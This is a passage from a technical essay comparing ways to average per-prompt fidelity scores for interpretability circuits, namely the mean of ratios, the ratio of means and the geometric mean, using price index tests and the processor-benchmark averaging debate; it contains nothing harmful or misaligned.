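The metric for agreement is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the circuit's and model's scores can differ by at most 2. If they differ on sample 78 by 80 times the full gap, the full gap is at most 0.025. Changing the subject from singular to plural therefore had almost no effect on the model's choice of verb. The circuit had hardly any behaviour to recover, so even a modest error was many times larger than the gap.

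The same pattern holds more generally. When Wu and colleagues ranked prompts by the size of their full gap, very high unfaithfulness mostly occurred where the gap was close to zero. The absolute error |*h* − *g*|, which involves no division, tended to be larger on prompts with large gaps. Both results can be true if the error grows with the gap, but less than proportionally.

They attribute this to what they call selective contribution scaling. The edges that matter most for the task contribute much more on prompts that produce a strong response than on prompts that produce a weak one, while the many minor edges contribute about the same on both. The invented numbers below show the consequence for a circuit with only the main edges.

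| | Main edges (= *h*) | Minor edges | Full gap *g* | Absolute error | Fidelity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong response | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Weak response | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 |

The circuit's error is larger on the first prompt, but its score is worse on the second. If the main edges contributed 0.8 on the weak prompt and the minor edges −0.3, the full gap would still be 0.5, but the fidelity ratio would be 1.60. Unfaithfulness is 0.6 either way, so these results don't show whether small gaps raise or lower a mean of ratios. Miller and colleagues' higher per-prompt average implies that small gaps raise it for the indirect object circuit.

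The correlations do not always hold for very small circuits. Many are also not statistically significant, which Wu and colleagues attribute to templates on which nearly every prompt already scores well. On the greater-than task, the absolute error rises with the gap and then falls, so they excluded the prompts with the largest gaps when calculating that correlation. This weakens the claim that errors grow with the gap, but doesn't affect the explanation of the extreme scores, which only requires that errors on small-gap prompts be no larger than on other prompts.

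### The case for scoring each prompt

The argument for a mean of ratios starts from a circuit paper's claim that the model uses a certain mechanism whenever it does the task. Each prompt is one instance of the task, and nothing in the claim makes one instance more important than another. If the fidelity ratio measures how much of the behaviour the circuit preserves on a prompt, the plain average of the ratios measures how much it preserves on a typical prompt. A ratio of means would mainly describe the prompts to which the model responds most strongly. Wu and colleagues favour averaging over the whole set, but they grant that the per-prompt average looks more reasonable at first and is easy to interpret.

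I find the premise about equal instances hard to dispute.

The premise about the ratio is the weak one. On a prompt like sample 78, the ratio is a poor measure of how much behaviour the circuit preserves, because there was almost none to preserve. Equal weights also don't give the prompts equal influence. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the one that scored 200 moved the average by 0.2, while an ordinary prompt that went from a perfect score to complete failure would move it by only 0.001.

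Per-prompt scores expose failures on single prompts, which supporters can also cite in their favor, but averaging the scores can hide those failures. A circuit that scores 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the other half has a mean of ratios of 1. To keep such deviations from canceling, one must remove the sign of each score's deviation from 1 before averaging, as Wu and colleagues do in their per-prompt version of unfaithfulness. For prompts A, B and C, that version gives (0.1 + 0.2 + 2.0)/3 = 0.77, whereas the mean of ratios differs from 1 by 0.57.

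This complicates the comparison in their paper. Their per-prompt score takes absolute values before averaging, while their score for the whole set adds up the signed gaps and then takes the absolute value. The two scores differ in how they weight prompts and in whether errors can cancel. One could weight prompts by their gaps without letting errors cancel, so an argument for those weights is not necessarily an argument for the ratio of means.

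### The case for the ratio of means

One of the two reasons Wu and colleagues give for preferring the ratio of means is that it matches how algorithms find circuits. A typical algorithm estimates how much the metric depends on each edge for each prompt. It averages these scores over the prompts and builds the circuit from the edges whose averages are largest in absolute value. The scores come from gradients, and the sum of the gradients of several metrics is the gradient of their sum. Averaging the scores therefore amounts to searching for the edges that explain the model's total behaviour over all the prompts. The ratio of means measures the success of that search because it compares the circuit's total with the model's total.

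The same reasoning shows how much each prompt influences which edges are chosen. With their scoring method, the scores of any set of edges through which the whole signal must pass add up to the prompt's full gap, so a prompt with a gap of 4 contributes 40 times as much to the totals as one with a gap of 0.1. Wu and colleagues concede that an algorithm could divide each prompt's metric by its full gap before adding up the scores. Every prompt would then contribute a total of 1, and the mean of ratios would be the matching score. The argument therefore depends on a convention that researchers could change.

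The match is also inexact. Hanna and colleagues, for instance, sometimes score edges by how much ablation changes the model's whole output distribution, then evaluate the circuit on a logit or probability difference, so the algorithm and the final score add up different quantities. And edge scores only estimate the effect of ablating thousands of edges together.

A more serious problem is that a score which matches the algorithm can miss the algorithm's mistakes. For example, suppose a model has edges whose contributions add up, and two prompts each have a full gap of 2. One edge contributes +1 on the first prompt and −1 on the second, and the other edges together contribute 1 and 3. The first edge's average score is zero, so the algorithm drops it. The remaining circuit recovers 1 out of 2 on the first prompt and 3 out of 2 on the second, so its ratio of means is 4/4 = 1, a perfect score,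 even though it lacks an edge that matters on both prompts. The mean of ratios is also 1 here, because the two full gaps are equal.

The other reason is that terrible scores on small-gap prompts should not dominate an average if they come from the division and not from a defect in the circuit. The ratio of means prevents this, since a prompt affects it through the shortfall *g* − *h*. Two prompts with the same shortfall count against the circuit equally, even if one has a tiny gap and a far worse ratio.

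The evidence supports this for the extreme scores. A summary of a circuit shouldn't depend on sample 78. But a bad score can matter even when the gap is small, as another case from the same paper shows. On the prompt "The teachers the parent", GPT-2 small favours the correct verb form by a probability difference of 0.12. The circuit found for that prompt gives 0.07. When the researchers used a circuit found for a differently built sentence, the result was −0.22, so the model favoured the wrong form. That error of 0.34 is large in absolute terms. It is also much larger than the error of 0.10 in the reverse experiment, where the other sentence had a stronger response of 0.35.

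Wu and colleagues chose this pair to show that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different sentence templates. The circuits for agreement fall into two groups with almost no edges in common. A test set that mixes templates may therefore mix mechanisms, and if the model responds more strongly to one template, the ratio of means will mostly reflect that template. Discounting small gaps is reasonable when they are scattered at random among the prompts, but less so when they belong to a particular kind of sentence.

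### Overshoot that hides shortfall

The main objection to the ratio of means is that it lets errors cancel. If a circuit exceeds the model on some prompts and falls short on others, the totals can agree even though the circuit is wrong on every prompt. Miller and colleagues suspected this of the indirect object circuit because its scores varied widely across prompts. Their most extreme scores are weak evidence for it, since a near-zero gap in the denominator can produce them without any large error. The wide interquartile range is better evidence because it covers the middle half of the scores, so a handful of tiny gaps can't widen it much.

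In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test by comparing the answers that circuits and models choose, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. They also calculated a ratio of means with an ablated baseline, using the margin of the right answer over its strongest competitor. Some of the circuits they studied came from human researchers and others from automated methods such as ACDC, which tests edges one by one, and EAP-IG, the gradient method of Hanna and colleagues.

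| Task and circuit | Ablation | Ratio of means | Same answer when model is right | Same answer when model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, manual (26 heads) | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Indirect objects, manual (26 heads) | Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Indirect objects, ACDC | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Indirect objects, EAP-IG | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
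| Docstrings, manual (8 heads) | Mean | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |

The last row shows how high margins on some prompts can cancel out failures on others. In the docstring task, a small model has to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The manual circuit has a nearly perfect ratio of means, 1.017, but on 22.9% of the prompts that the model gets right, it ranks a wrong answer above the right one. On those prompts its margin is negative and the model's is positive. Since a ratio above 1 means that the circuit's average margin is higher than the model's, it must exceed the model on other prompts by enough to make up for these failures. Zhang and colleagues don't state this inference, but it follows from their figures.

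The indirect object circuit has a different problem. It reproduces almost all of the model's correct answers but few of its mistakes, and the mistakes hardly affect the ratio of means because they are rare. Suppose the model gets 7 of 1,000 prompts wrong, with a logit difference of −0.5 on each and a mean of 3.56 over the whole set. A circuit that recovers 90% of the logit difference on every prompt, including those seven, has a ratio of means of 0.900. If it instead chooses the right name on all seven, with a logit difference of 1 on each, the ratio rises to 0.903. The score rises even though the circuit is now a worse account of the model, because choosing the right name where the model chose the wrong one counts as overshoot.

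The mean of ratios would at least correctly fall, from 0.900 to 0.880, but that is a small drop for a circuit that now misses all of the model's errors. A single near-zero gap could easily change the mean by more than that.

Circuits might do worse on the model's mistakes because the model tends to make mistakes when it is nearly undecided, so even a good circuit could give the other answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared the mistakes with correct answers that had equally small margins. The difference shrank in some multiple-choice tasks, but the circuits still did worse on mistakes in every indirect object setting. Being lenient about small gaps, as Wu and colleagues recommend, would in this case mean overlooking a real defect.

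Zhang and colleagues partly repaired the defect by restoring 63 combinations of head and token position to the manual circuit. On a fresh set of 26,000 prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong, this raised the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The circuit had left out computations that produce specific wrong answers, and a ratio of means of 0.956 gave little reason to look for them.

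### What the spread adds

Both averages can equal 1 for a circuit that differs from the model on every prompt, so changing the formula does not stop errors in opposite directions from cancelling. Reporting the spread of the per-prompt ratios helps more. A circuit whose ratios all lie between 0.85 and 0.90 supports a stronger claim than one with the same average but ratios from 0.4 to 1.4, because only the first behaves like the model on individual prompts.

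Circuits of similar size can score quite differently under the two views. The EAP-IG circuit that Zhang and colleagues tested on indirect objects has 6,498 edges and, with resample ablation, a ratio of means of 0.905, which is 0.095 from 1. Wu and colleagues allowed 6,000 edges on the same task and used a separate circuit for each prompt, but single prompts were still more than 0.2 from 1 on average. The comparison is rough because the methods and prompts differ, and small gaps probably account for part of the higher figure.

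Small gaps inflate some measures of spread more than others. The standard deviation of fidelity ratios is even more sensitive to them than the mean, because it squares deviations. The interquartile range, which Miller and colleagues report, is much more robust. Their advice to look at the worst case is harder to follow with ratios, because the worst prompt will often be one like sample 78, where the model did almost nothing.

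It works better with errors in the metric's own units. For prompts A, B and C, the recovered gap minus the full gap is −0.4, −0.4 and +0.2 logits, so prompt C, which has the most extreme ratio, has the smallest error. A plot of *h* against *g* shows this. A faithful circuit's prompts lie close to the diagonal, and a prompt with a tiny gap and a small error stays near it however extreme its ratio. If the metric is a logit difference without a baseline, a prompt on which the circuit reverses the model's answer falls in a quadrant where *h* and *g* have opposite signs.

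The interquartile range can also miss failures, because it excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the prompt scores. GPT-2 small gets the indirect object wrong on less than 1% of the prompts, so a circuit could reproduce none of these mistakes without noticeably changing the quartiles. Detecting that failure requires a separate count for the prompts the model gets wrong and a test set large enough to contain more than a few of them.

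## What the tests of price index theory say about each formula

Researchers on both sides of the circuit dispute argue mainly from cases in which the other average gives an unreasonable result. Price statisticians do this more systematically with the test approach. They list properties a sensible index should have, such as staying at 1 when no price has changed, and check which formulas have them. The approach suits data without weights. Diewert, in *Consumer Price Statistics in the UK*, counts it as one of only two ways to choose a formula when the statistician knows prices but not the quantities that would weight them. The other is to treat the index as a statistical estimate.

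Let *P*(*g*, *h*) be any formula that turns a list of full gaps *g* and a list of recovered gaps *h* into one score. The price tests assume positive prices, so this section assumes that all gaps are positive. The table's results for the Carli, Dutot and Jevons indices come from Levell and Diewert, and the translations replace prices with gaps.

| Test | Requirement for fidelity scores | Mean of ratios (Carli) | Ratio of means (Dutot) | Geometric mean (Jevons) |
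|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A circuit that recovers every gap exactly scores 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportionality | Multiplying all recovered gaps by one number multiplies the score by it | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Monotonicity | The score rises with any recovered gap and falls with any full gap | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Mean value | The score lies between the lowest and highest fidelity ratios | Pass | Pass | Pass |
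| Commensurability | Changing the units of a single item has no effect | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Time reversal | Exchanging the two lists gives the reciprocal score | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Circularity | Scores multiply along a chain of comparisons | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Price bouncing | Shuffling the values and then shuffling them back gives a chained score of 1 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

### The tests that all three pass

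The identity test requires that *P*(*g*, *g*) = 1, and the proportionality test requires that *P*(*g*, λ*h*) = λ*P*(*g*, *h*) for any positive number λ. Together they imply that a circuit that recovers 70% of every gap must score 0.70. A companion test requires the score to halve if all the full gaps double. A change of units that affects every item equally therefore leaves the score unchanged, whether a paper reports loss in bits or in natural-log units.

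The median fidelity ratio, which the study of judge models reports, passes the identity and proportionality tests but fails the monotonicity test, because raising the score on the best prompt does not change the median.

The mean value property follows from monotonicity, proportionality and identity. If *m* is the lowest fidelity ratio, every recovered gap $h_i$ is at least $m g_i$. By monotonicity, the score is at least *P*(*g*, *mg*), which equals *m* by proportionality and identity. The same argument with the highest ratio gives the upper limit. Diewert credits a result of this kind to the mathematician Wolfgang Eichhorn. Diewert regards all the tests so far as uncontroversial, along with continuity and the requirement that the order of the items shouldn't matter. The three averages pass all of these, so any choice between the averages has to rest on the remaining tests.

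### Commensurability

If a statistician records the price of a pair of gloves instead of a single glove, both the old and the new price double. Nothing has happened to the cost of gloves, so the index should stay the same. This is Levell's illustration of commensurability, which in general allows a different change of units for every product:

$$P(\lambda_1 g_1,\dots,\lambda_n g_n;\ \lambda_1 h_1,\dots,\lambda_n h_n)=P(g,h)$$

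The ratio of means fails the commensurability test because it depends on the units used for each task. Suppose two tasks each have a full gap of 2, and a circuit recovers 1.8 on one and 1.0 on the other. The fidelity ratios are 0.9 and 0.5, so the mean of ratios and the ratio of means are both 0.70, and the geometric mean is 0.67. If the first task is measured in units ten times smaller, its full gap becomes 20 and the recovered gap becomes 18. The ratio of means rises to 19/22 = 0.86, while the other two averages don't change. The ratio of means approaches 0.9 as the first task's units get smaller and 0.5 as they get larger, so a researcher could get any value in between from the same circuit.

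Suppose each λ is 1 divided by that item's full gap. Every full gap then becomes 1 and every recovered gap becomes a fidelity ratio, so a formula that passes the commensurability test can depend only on the ratios. It must treat a tiny gap and a large gap alike if their ratios are the same. The ratio of means fails the test because it does not treat them alike, and Wu and colleagues prefer it for that same reason.

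In these units, the ratio of means also equals the mean of ratios, as Diewert notes for prices set to 1 in the starting period. Dividing by the full gap before averaging is in effect a choice of units.

How much the Dutot formula's failure matters depends on the products. If the products in a group are nearly identical, it makes sense to measure them all in the same unit, and any change of unit then applies to all of them and cancels out. Price statisticians therefore disagree about whether the test should apply to groups of similar products, although virtually all accept it for broader indices. Diewert considers the failure serious when the products are varied, because a statistician could then alter the index just by redefining some of the units. In an appendix on telephone charges, he finds that changing the units makes a huge difference to the Dutot index.

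Prompts from a single task resemble the nearly identical products. The gaps on the indirect object prompts are all measured in logits, and no one would rescale the gap on just one prompt. A set of tasks like that of Hanna and colleagues, where some are measured by logit difference and others by probability difference, is more like the varied group. A ratio of means over all the tasks would mostly reflect the ones measured in logits, because their gaps are larger.

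### Time reversal and the bias of the mean of ratios

Swapping the starting and current prices should turn an index into its reciprocal, so that *P*(*h*, *g*) = 1/*P*(*g*, *h*). Diewert quotes the economist Irving Fisher, who argued for this in 1922. If sugar costs twice as much in 1918 as in 1913, it costs half as much in 1913 as in 1918, and an average over many goods should behave the same way. The ratio of means and the geometric mean pass this test because the swap inverts their fractions.

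The mean of ratios fails, and it always errs in the same direction. Write $r_i$ for the fidelity ratio of item *i*. The forward score times the backward score is

$$\left(\frac1n\sum_i r_i\right)\left(\frac1n\sum_j \frac1{r_j}\right)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{r_i}{r_j}$$

The double sum has *n* terms with *i* = *j*, each equal to 1. The other terms form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs *x* + 1/*x*. Each pair equals 2 + (*x* − 1)²/*x*, so it is at least 2. The double sum is therefore at least *n* + *n*(*n* − 1) = *n*², and the product is at least 1. It equals 1 only if all the ratios are the same.

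In Levell's example, one shop charges 1 for a product and another charges 1.25. The shops swap prices in one period and swap back in the next. The price relatives are 1.25 and 0.8 each time, so the Carli index rises by 2.5% twice, or 5.06% in total, although both prices are back where they started. If the shops swapped every month for a year, the chained index would rise by about 34%. Levell's price bouncing test rules out this behaviour. He notes that "bias" here is Fisher's term for a foreseeable tendency to err in one direction, not a difference between the formula's expected value and the quantity a statistician wants to estimate.

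Many statistical offices have abandoned the Carli formula. Levell cites a survey in which none of 27 other European countries used it in their national indices, and he lists Canada, Luxembourg, Australia, Italy and Switzerland among those that dropped it between 1978 and 2000. Diewert says the EU's harmonized index excludes the formula because it fails the time reversal test.

Fisher also repaired the Carli index. Calculating it backwards and taking the reciprocal gives the harmonic mean of the price relatives, which is biased downwards. The geometric mean of the Carli index and this harmonic mean passes the time reversal test but still fails circularity. It is the second of the two replacements that Diewert suggested for the Retail Prices Index.

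### Circularity

A chain of comparisons should give the same result as a direct one:

$$P(g,h)\,P(h,k)=P(g,k)$$

In a price index, *g*, *h* and *k* are the prices in three successive periods. For circuits, they could be the full gaps, the gaps a large circuit recovers and the gaps a smaller circuit inside it recovers, all measured from the same ablated baseline. If the large circuit recovers 90% of the model's behaviour and the small one recovers 80% of what the large one recovers, we would like to conclude that the small circuit recovers 72% of the model's behaviour.

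With a mean of ratios, this conclusion may be wrong. Suppose two prompts each have a full gap of 10. The large circuit recovers 9 and 6, and the small circuit recovers 4.5 and 5.4. The large circuit scores 0.75 against the model, and the small circuit scores 0.70 against the large one. The product of these scores is 0.525, but the small circuit scores 0.495 directly against the model. The difference of −0.03 is the covariance between the ratios for the first step (0.9 and 0.6) and those for the second (0.5 and 0.9). The covariance is negative because the small circuit retains a smaller share of the large circuit's recovery on the prompt where the large circuit did better. The ratio of means gives 0.75 × 0.66 = 0.495, which equals the direct score.

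Levell credits Eichhorn and Joachim Voeller with the general result. A formula passes circularity if and only if it has the form

$$P(g,h)=\frac{f(h)}{f(g)}$$

where *f* is a function of one list of positive numbers and takes positive values. If a formula has this form, *f*(*h*) cancels when the two links of the chain are multiplied. For the other direction, pick any fixed list *c* and define *f*(*h*) as *P*(*c*, *h*). Circularity gives *P*(*c*, *g*)*P*(*g*, *h*) = *P*(*c*, *h*), and dividing by *P*(*c*, *g*) leaves *f*(*h*)/*f*(*g*). For the ratio of means, *f* is the arithmetic mean, and for the geometric mean it is the geometric mean. No such *f* exists for the mean of ratios. Time reversal is the special case in which the chain returns to its starting point.

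The theorem is awkward for circuits because it implies that every formula that passes circularity and treats the items alike ignores which recovered gap belongs to which prompt. Suppose all the entries in a list *c* are equal. Reordering the items then leaves *c* unchanged, so *f*(*h*)/*f*(*c*) can't depend on the order of *h*. Therefore neither *f*(*h*) nor *f*(*h*)/*f*(*g*) can depend on that order.

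For example, a circuit recovers 2 on a prompt with a full gap of 4, and 4 on a prompt with a full gap of 2. It is wrong by a factor of two both times, but the ratio of means and the geometric mean are both 1, a perfect score. The mean of ratios is 1.25, which at least isn't perfect, although it suggests the circuit overshoots.

Jörgen Dalén, a price statistician, proposed this insensitivity as a test because shops that only swap prices with one another shouldn't cause inflation. Diewert calls the test suspect because a statistician should compare each product with the same product in the same shop. His objection is even stronger for circuits, because a circuit is supposed to reproduce what the model does on each prompt.

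The geometric mean is the only continuous formula that satisfies commensurability, circularity and proportionality and counts all items equally. Commensurability means the score doesn't depend on units, so it must be some function *F* of the fidelity ratios alone. Circularity means scores multiply along chains, so *F*(*x*)*F*(*y*) = *F*(*xy*), where *xy* multiplies the two lists item by item. A continuous function with this property is a product of powers of the ratios. Counting the items equally makes all the powers the same, and proportionality makes each of them 1/*n*.

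### Comparing a circuit with the model, and methods with each other

Fisher's case for time reversal assumes that there is no reason to prefer one direction of calculation over the other. Researchers who compare a circuit with a model do have a reason, because the model is what they want to explain, and nobody asks what share of the circuit's behaviour the model recovers. On prompts A, B and C from the earlier example, the mean of ratios is 1.57 forwards and 0.90 backwards. It fails the test, which requires a backward figure of 0.64, the reciprocal of 1.57, but no one would use the backward figure. Researchers can also easily do without circularity, since they can compare the smaller circuit with the model directly.

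Two methods for finding circuits have no natural order, so either can be the baseline. Suppose one method scores 0.4 and 0.8 on two tasks, and another scores 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing the second method's scores by the first's gives ratios of 2 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.25, so the second method appears 25% better. Dividing the other way round also gives a mean of 1.25, so the first method appears 25% better too. If four successive papers each switched to the other method and reported the gain over the previous paper in this way, the reported ratios would multiply to about 2.44, an improvement of 144%, even though the fourth paper would be using the original method with its original scores.

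The problem disappears if each paper averages before comparing. Both methods have a mean score of 0.6, and 0.6/0.6 = 1. In general, the comparison is

$$\frac{\frac1n\sum_i r_i^{\,\text{new}}}{\frac1n\sum_i r_i^{\,\text{old}}}$$

where the *r*'s are fidelity ratios with the model's full gaps as denominators. This has the form *f*(new)/*f*(old), with the arithmetic mean as *f*, so it passes both time reversal and circularity. A leaderboard that lists every method's mean of ratios is therefore free of the Carli bias when readers compare its entries. The bias arises only if someone re-expresses each item's score relative to a reference method and then averages.

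The leaderboard's ranking can still depend on the normalizer, the value each recovered gap is divided by. For example, circuit D recovers 1.8 and 1.0 logits on two tasks, and circuit E recovers 1.2 and 1.8. The normalizer could be the model's full gaps, which are 2 logits on both tasks, or the gaps recovered by an older circuit, which are 1.0 and 2.0.

| Circuit and normalizer | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean of ratios | Ratio of means | Geometric mean |
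|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, divided by full gaps | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| E, divided by full gaps | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| D, divided by the older circuit | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| E, divided by the older circuit | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

The mean of ratios ranks E above D when scores are divided by the model's scores, but below D when they are divided by the older circuit's. E scores 0.6 logits lower than D on the first task and 0.8 higher on the second, and the normalizer determines how much weight each difference gets. The older circuit scored poorly on the first task, so dividing by its score magnifies D's advantage there.

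The geometric mean puts E ahead of D by a factor of 1.095 in both cases, because the normalizer contributes the same factor to both circuits' means, and that factor cancels in their ratio. No other average of the normalized scores that satisfies the conditions in the last proof has this property. The ratio of means also keeps E ahead, by a factor of 1.07, but only because it compares total recovered gaps rather than averaging normalized scores. Its ranking therefore depends on the units.

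This dependence is less worrying for circuits than it looks in the table, because the intact model is a much more natural normalizer than any other circuit. But the full gap also depends on the ablated baseline, which researchers can choose.

### The debate over processor benchmarks

Computer architects have argued about the same question since the 1980s. They time a set of programs on different processors, often divide each time by that of a reference machine, and want to combine the results into one figure for each processor. In 1986, Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* that normalized results should be averaged with the geometric mean, because the choice of reference machine then doesn't affect the comparison.

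One of their tables shows the problem. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) reprints its times and adds the geometric means. The last three rows below follow from the same times.

| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for program 1 (weight 0.6) | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time for program 2 (weight 0.4) | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean of times | 28 | 38 | 32 |
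| Weighted geometric mean of times | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |
| Weighted mean of ratios, relative to X | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| Weighted mean of ratios, relative to Y | 1.40 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Weighted mean of ratios, relative to Z | 1.10 | 1.75 | 1.00 |

Lower figures are better. By the mean of ratios, each processor is the fastest when it is the reference, so its manufacturer could truthfully report that it beats the other two. The geometric mean ranks Y first, X second and Z third, whichever processor is the reference.

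Smith objects that Y is actually the slowest. He considers the time needed to do a given amount of work the ultimate measure of performance, and if the weights describe the real workload, Y takes the longest to complete it. He grants that the geometric mean is consistent but calls it "consistently wrong". In his own example, one computer runs two programs of equal size in 1 second and 1,000 seconds, and another runs them in 10 and 100. The geometric mean of their speeds is the same, although the first computer takes nine times as long to finish both programs.

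Smith recommends adding up the times first and normalizing afterwards, if at all. For speeds, he recommends the harmonic mean, which for programs of equal size is the total number of operations divided by the total time. Both methods amount to a ratio of means. Fleming and Wallace had also used this table to argue that one can average raw times directly, so the disagreement is narrower than Smith's language suggests and concerns what to do with results that are already normalized. The textbook supplement *Choosing the Right Mean* agrees with Smith on the main drawback of geometric means, which is that they don't predict how long a workload will take.

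Smith's argument applies to fidelity scores only if the sum of the gaps is meaningful. It is meaningful for next-token loss, because losses add up over a text and the total measures how improbable the whole text is under the model. The ratio of means then gives the share of a meaningful total. Logit differences on separate prompts don't add up to anything a user of the model would notice, so Smith's principle gives no reason to sum them, although there may be other reasons to.

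The debate has since moved on to benchmarks for AI systems. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) applied it to language-processing leaderboards, and cites Smith for the rule that the geometric mean suits results normalized by one of the competitors, although Smith was attacking that rule. *GSO* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents try to make software run faster, uses the harmonic mean, partly because speedups of 0.1 and 1,000 have a geometric mean of 10 even though one test now runs ten times slower. Their harmonic mean is 0.2.

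Fidelity ratios of 0.1 and 10 have a geometric mean of exactly 1. Their harmonic mean, about 0.2, reflects the shortfall, but the harmonic mean hardly responds to overshoot. For ratios of 1 and 10, it is about 1.8, nearly the same as for two ratios of 1.8.

The choice of average can also change which system ranks first. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), another test of agents that speed up programs, Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean speedup, 2.13, but GPT-6 Astra has the highest main score. That score ranks models in the same order as a harmonic mean in which failed or slower programs count as no speedup.

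*Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) uses the geometric mean to compare the running times of different fixes for the same software fault, because no fix is the natural reference. It explains that related studies mostly use the harmonic mean because they compare everything with a fixed expert solution. Whether there is a natural reference also matters for circuits.

*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) is the most detailed recent defence of the geometric mean. It separates two uses of a mean, estimating a typical value from repeated measurements and scoring systems to rank them. For scoring, the right mean depends on which changes should count equally, not on the distribution of the data. The geometric mean is right if a 10% improvement should count the same on every program, and the total time is right if a saving of one second should. In the SPEC processor benchmarks, one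 program takes 503 seconds on a certain machine and another takes 113, but that doesn't make the first 4.5 times as important. Nematallah argues that Smith, and a 2024 article by Lieven Eeckhout that also recommends the harmonic mean, wrongly assume that the programs run one after another.

I think this is the most useful way to put the question, but it supports the geometric mean less strongly in interpretability than in computer architecture. With a geometric mean, raising a task's fidelity from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as much as raising it from 0.45 to 0.90. That is reasonable for speed, because doubling it means the same thing at any starting speed. But fidelity is a share of the model's behaviour, so explaining another 5% would count as much as explaining another 45%.

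The closest parallel to a fidelity ratio that Nematallah discusses is a cache's hit ratio, the share of memory requests that a processor can answer from its fast memory. He recommends calculating a program's overall hit ratio as the arithmetic mean of its sections' hit ratios, weighted by their number of requests. This equals total hits divided by total requests, so it is again a ratio of means. The parallel works when the full gaps add up to a meaningful total, as with loss over a text. For independent benchmarks, he generally prefers the geometric mean, even when other researchers use the arithmetic mean.

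### Which tests are binding

Price statisticians disagree about how much the disputed tests matter. Levell reports that Eichhorn and Voeller treated as indisputable only identity, monotonicity, proportionality and indifference to a common change of units, and wrote that an index need not "necessarily" pass time reversal or circularity. Diewert finds it difficult to accept an index that gives a different answer when the direction of time is reversed, and Fisher considered this failure enough to condemn the Carli formula.

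Levell notes that replacing the Carli formula in the Retail Prices Index would reduce the bias of the whole index but not make it reversible, because the formulas that combine its lowest-level groups also fail time reversal. Likewise, taking geometric means over prompts reduces a benchmark's bias but doesn't make it reversible if the results are then averaged arithmetically over tasks.

For prices, Levell avoids the disagreement by pointing out that the Jevons index passes every test on his list, so it ranks first however one weights the tests. This argument works only if passing a test is never a disadvantage. When a circuit is compared with its model, passing the circularity test is a disadvantage, because the score then can't depend on which recovered gap belongs to which prompt. Time reversal has little use in that comparison, and commensurability matters only if the items have different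 units. For prompts from one task, the tests therefore don't rule out any of the three averages. They do rule out the mean of ratios when researchers compare methods item by item, and the ratio of means when tasks have different metrics.

Even monotonicity, which no one disputes for prices, is unsuitable when the aim is a circuit that behaves as the model does. Monotonicity requires the score to rise whenever a recovered gap grows, but if the gap is already too large, further growth should lower the score.

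Any continuous formula that passes the monotonicity test also lets errors cancel, so none of the three averages can prevent it. A circuit that recovers every gap exactly scores 1. If one recovered gap is reduced very slightly, the score falls below 1. If another is then raised gradually, the score climbs continuously until it passes 1. When it equals 1, the circuit is wrong on two prompts but has the same score as before. The per-prompt unfaithfulness of Wu and colleagues prevents this only by failing the test, since recovering more of a gap improves the score up to the full gap and worsens it beyond that.

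## Negative values, small gaps and arbitrary baselines

Prices are always positive, and a price of zero would always mean that the product is free. The gaps used in fidelity scores are differences between two measurements, so they can be zero or negative. Their zero point also depends on how the researcher chose to ablate the model.

### Zeros, negative ratios and the geometric mean

The geometric mean fails most visibly. A single ratio of 0 makes the mean 0, so a circuit with fidelity ratios of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 gets the same score as one that recovers nothing on any prompt. Negative ratios, which occur when a circuit moves the metric in the opposite direction to the model, are worse. Their logarithms are undefined, and so is the *n*th root of a negative product if *n* is even. Two negative ratios can also cancel out. The ratios −2, −0.5 and 1 multiply to 1, which gives a perfect geometric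 mean of 1, although the circuit moves the metric in the wrong direction on two of the three prompts.

A common repair is to replace every value below some small floor with the floor. Wong, Das and Dhami (2026) do this in *The Token Efficiency Index*, which scores how economically organizations use AI models. They rescale three metrics so that the worst organization on each gets 0 and the best gets 1. Their main score uses another method, but they also calculate a geometric mean as a check, with a floor of 10⁻⁹. They write that the floor has a negligible effect on other scores.

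That is true of organizations without a zero, but the floor largely determines the result for an organization with one. With a floor of 10⁻⁹, an organization that is best on two metrics and worst on the third scores 0.001, the cube root of the floor. An organization that scores 0.01 on all three metrics gets 0.01, ten times as much.

The same happens with three fidelity ratios of 0.9, 0.8 and 0:

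| Floor | Geometric mean of 0.9, 0.8 and the floor |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0009 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.009 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.090 |
| 10⁻² | 0.193 |

A circuit that recovers 10% on every prompt scores 0.100, so it ranks above this one with the first three floors and below it with the last. The data don't determine where the floor should be. The effect of a single floored value shrinks as the number of items grows, and one value of 10⁻⁹ among a thousand lowers the geometric mean by only about 2%. But if a tenth of the prompts are at that floor, they multiply the score by about 0.13, and raising the floor to 10⁻³ changes that factor to 0.5.

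A floor also gives all failures the same score. A circuit that has no effect on a prompt and one that reverses the model's answer both score 10⁻⁹.

### When the full gap is negative

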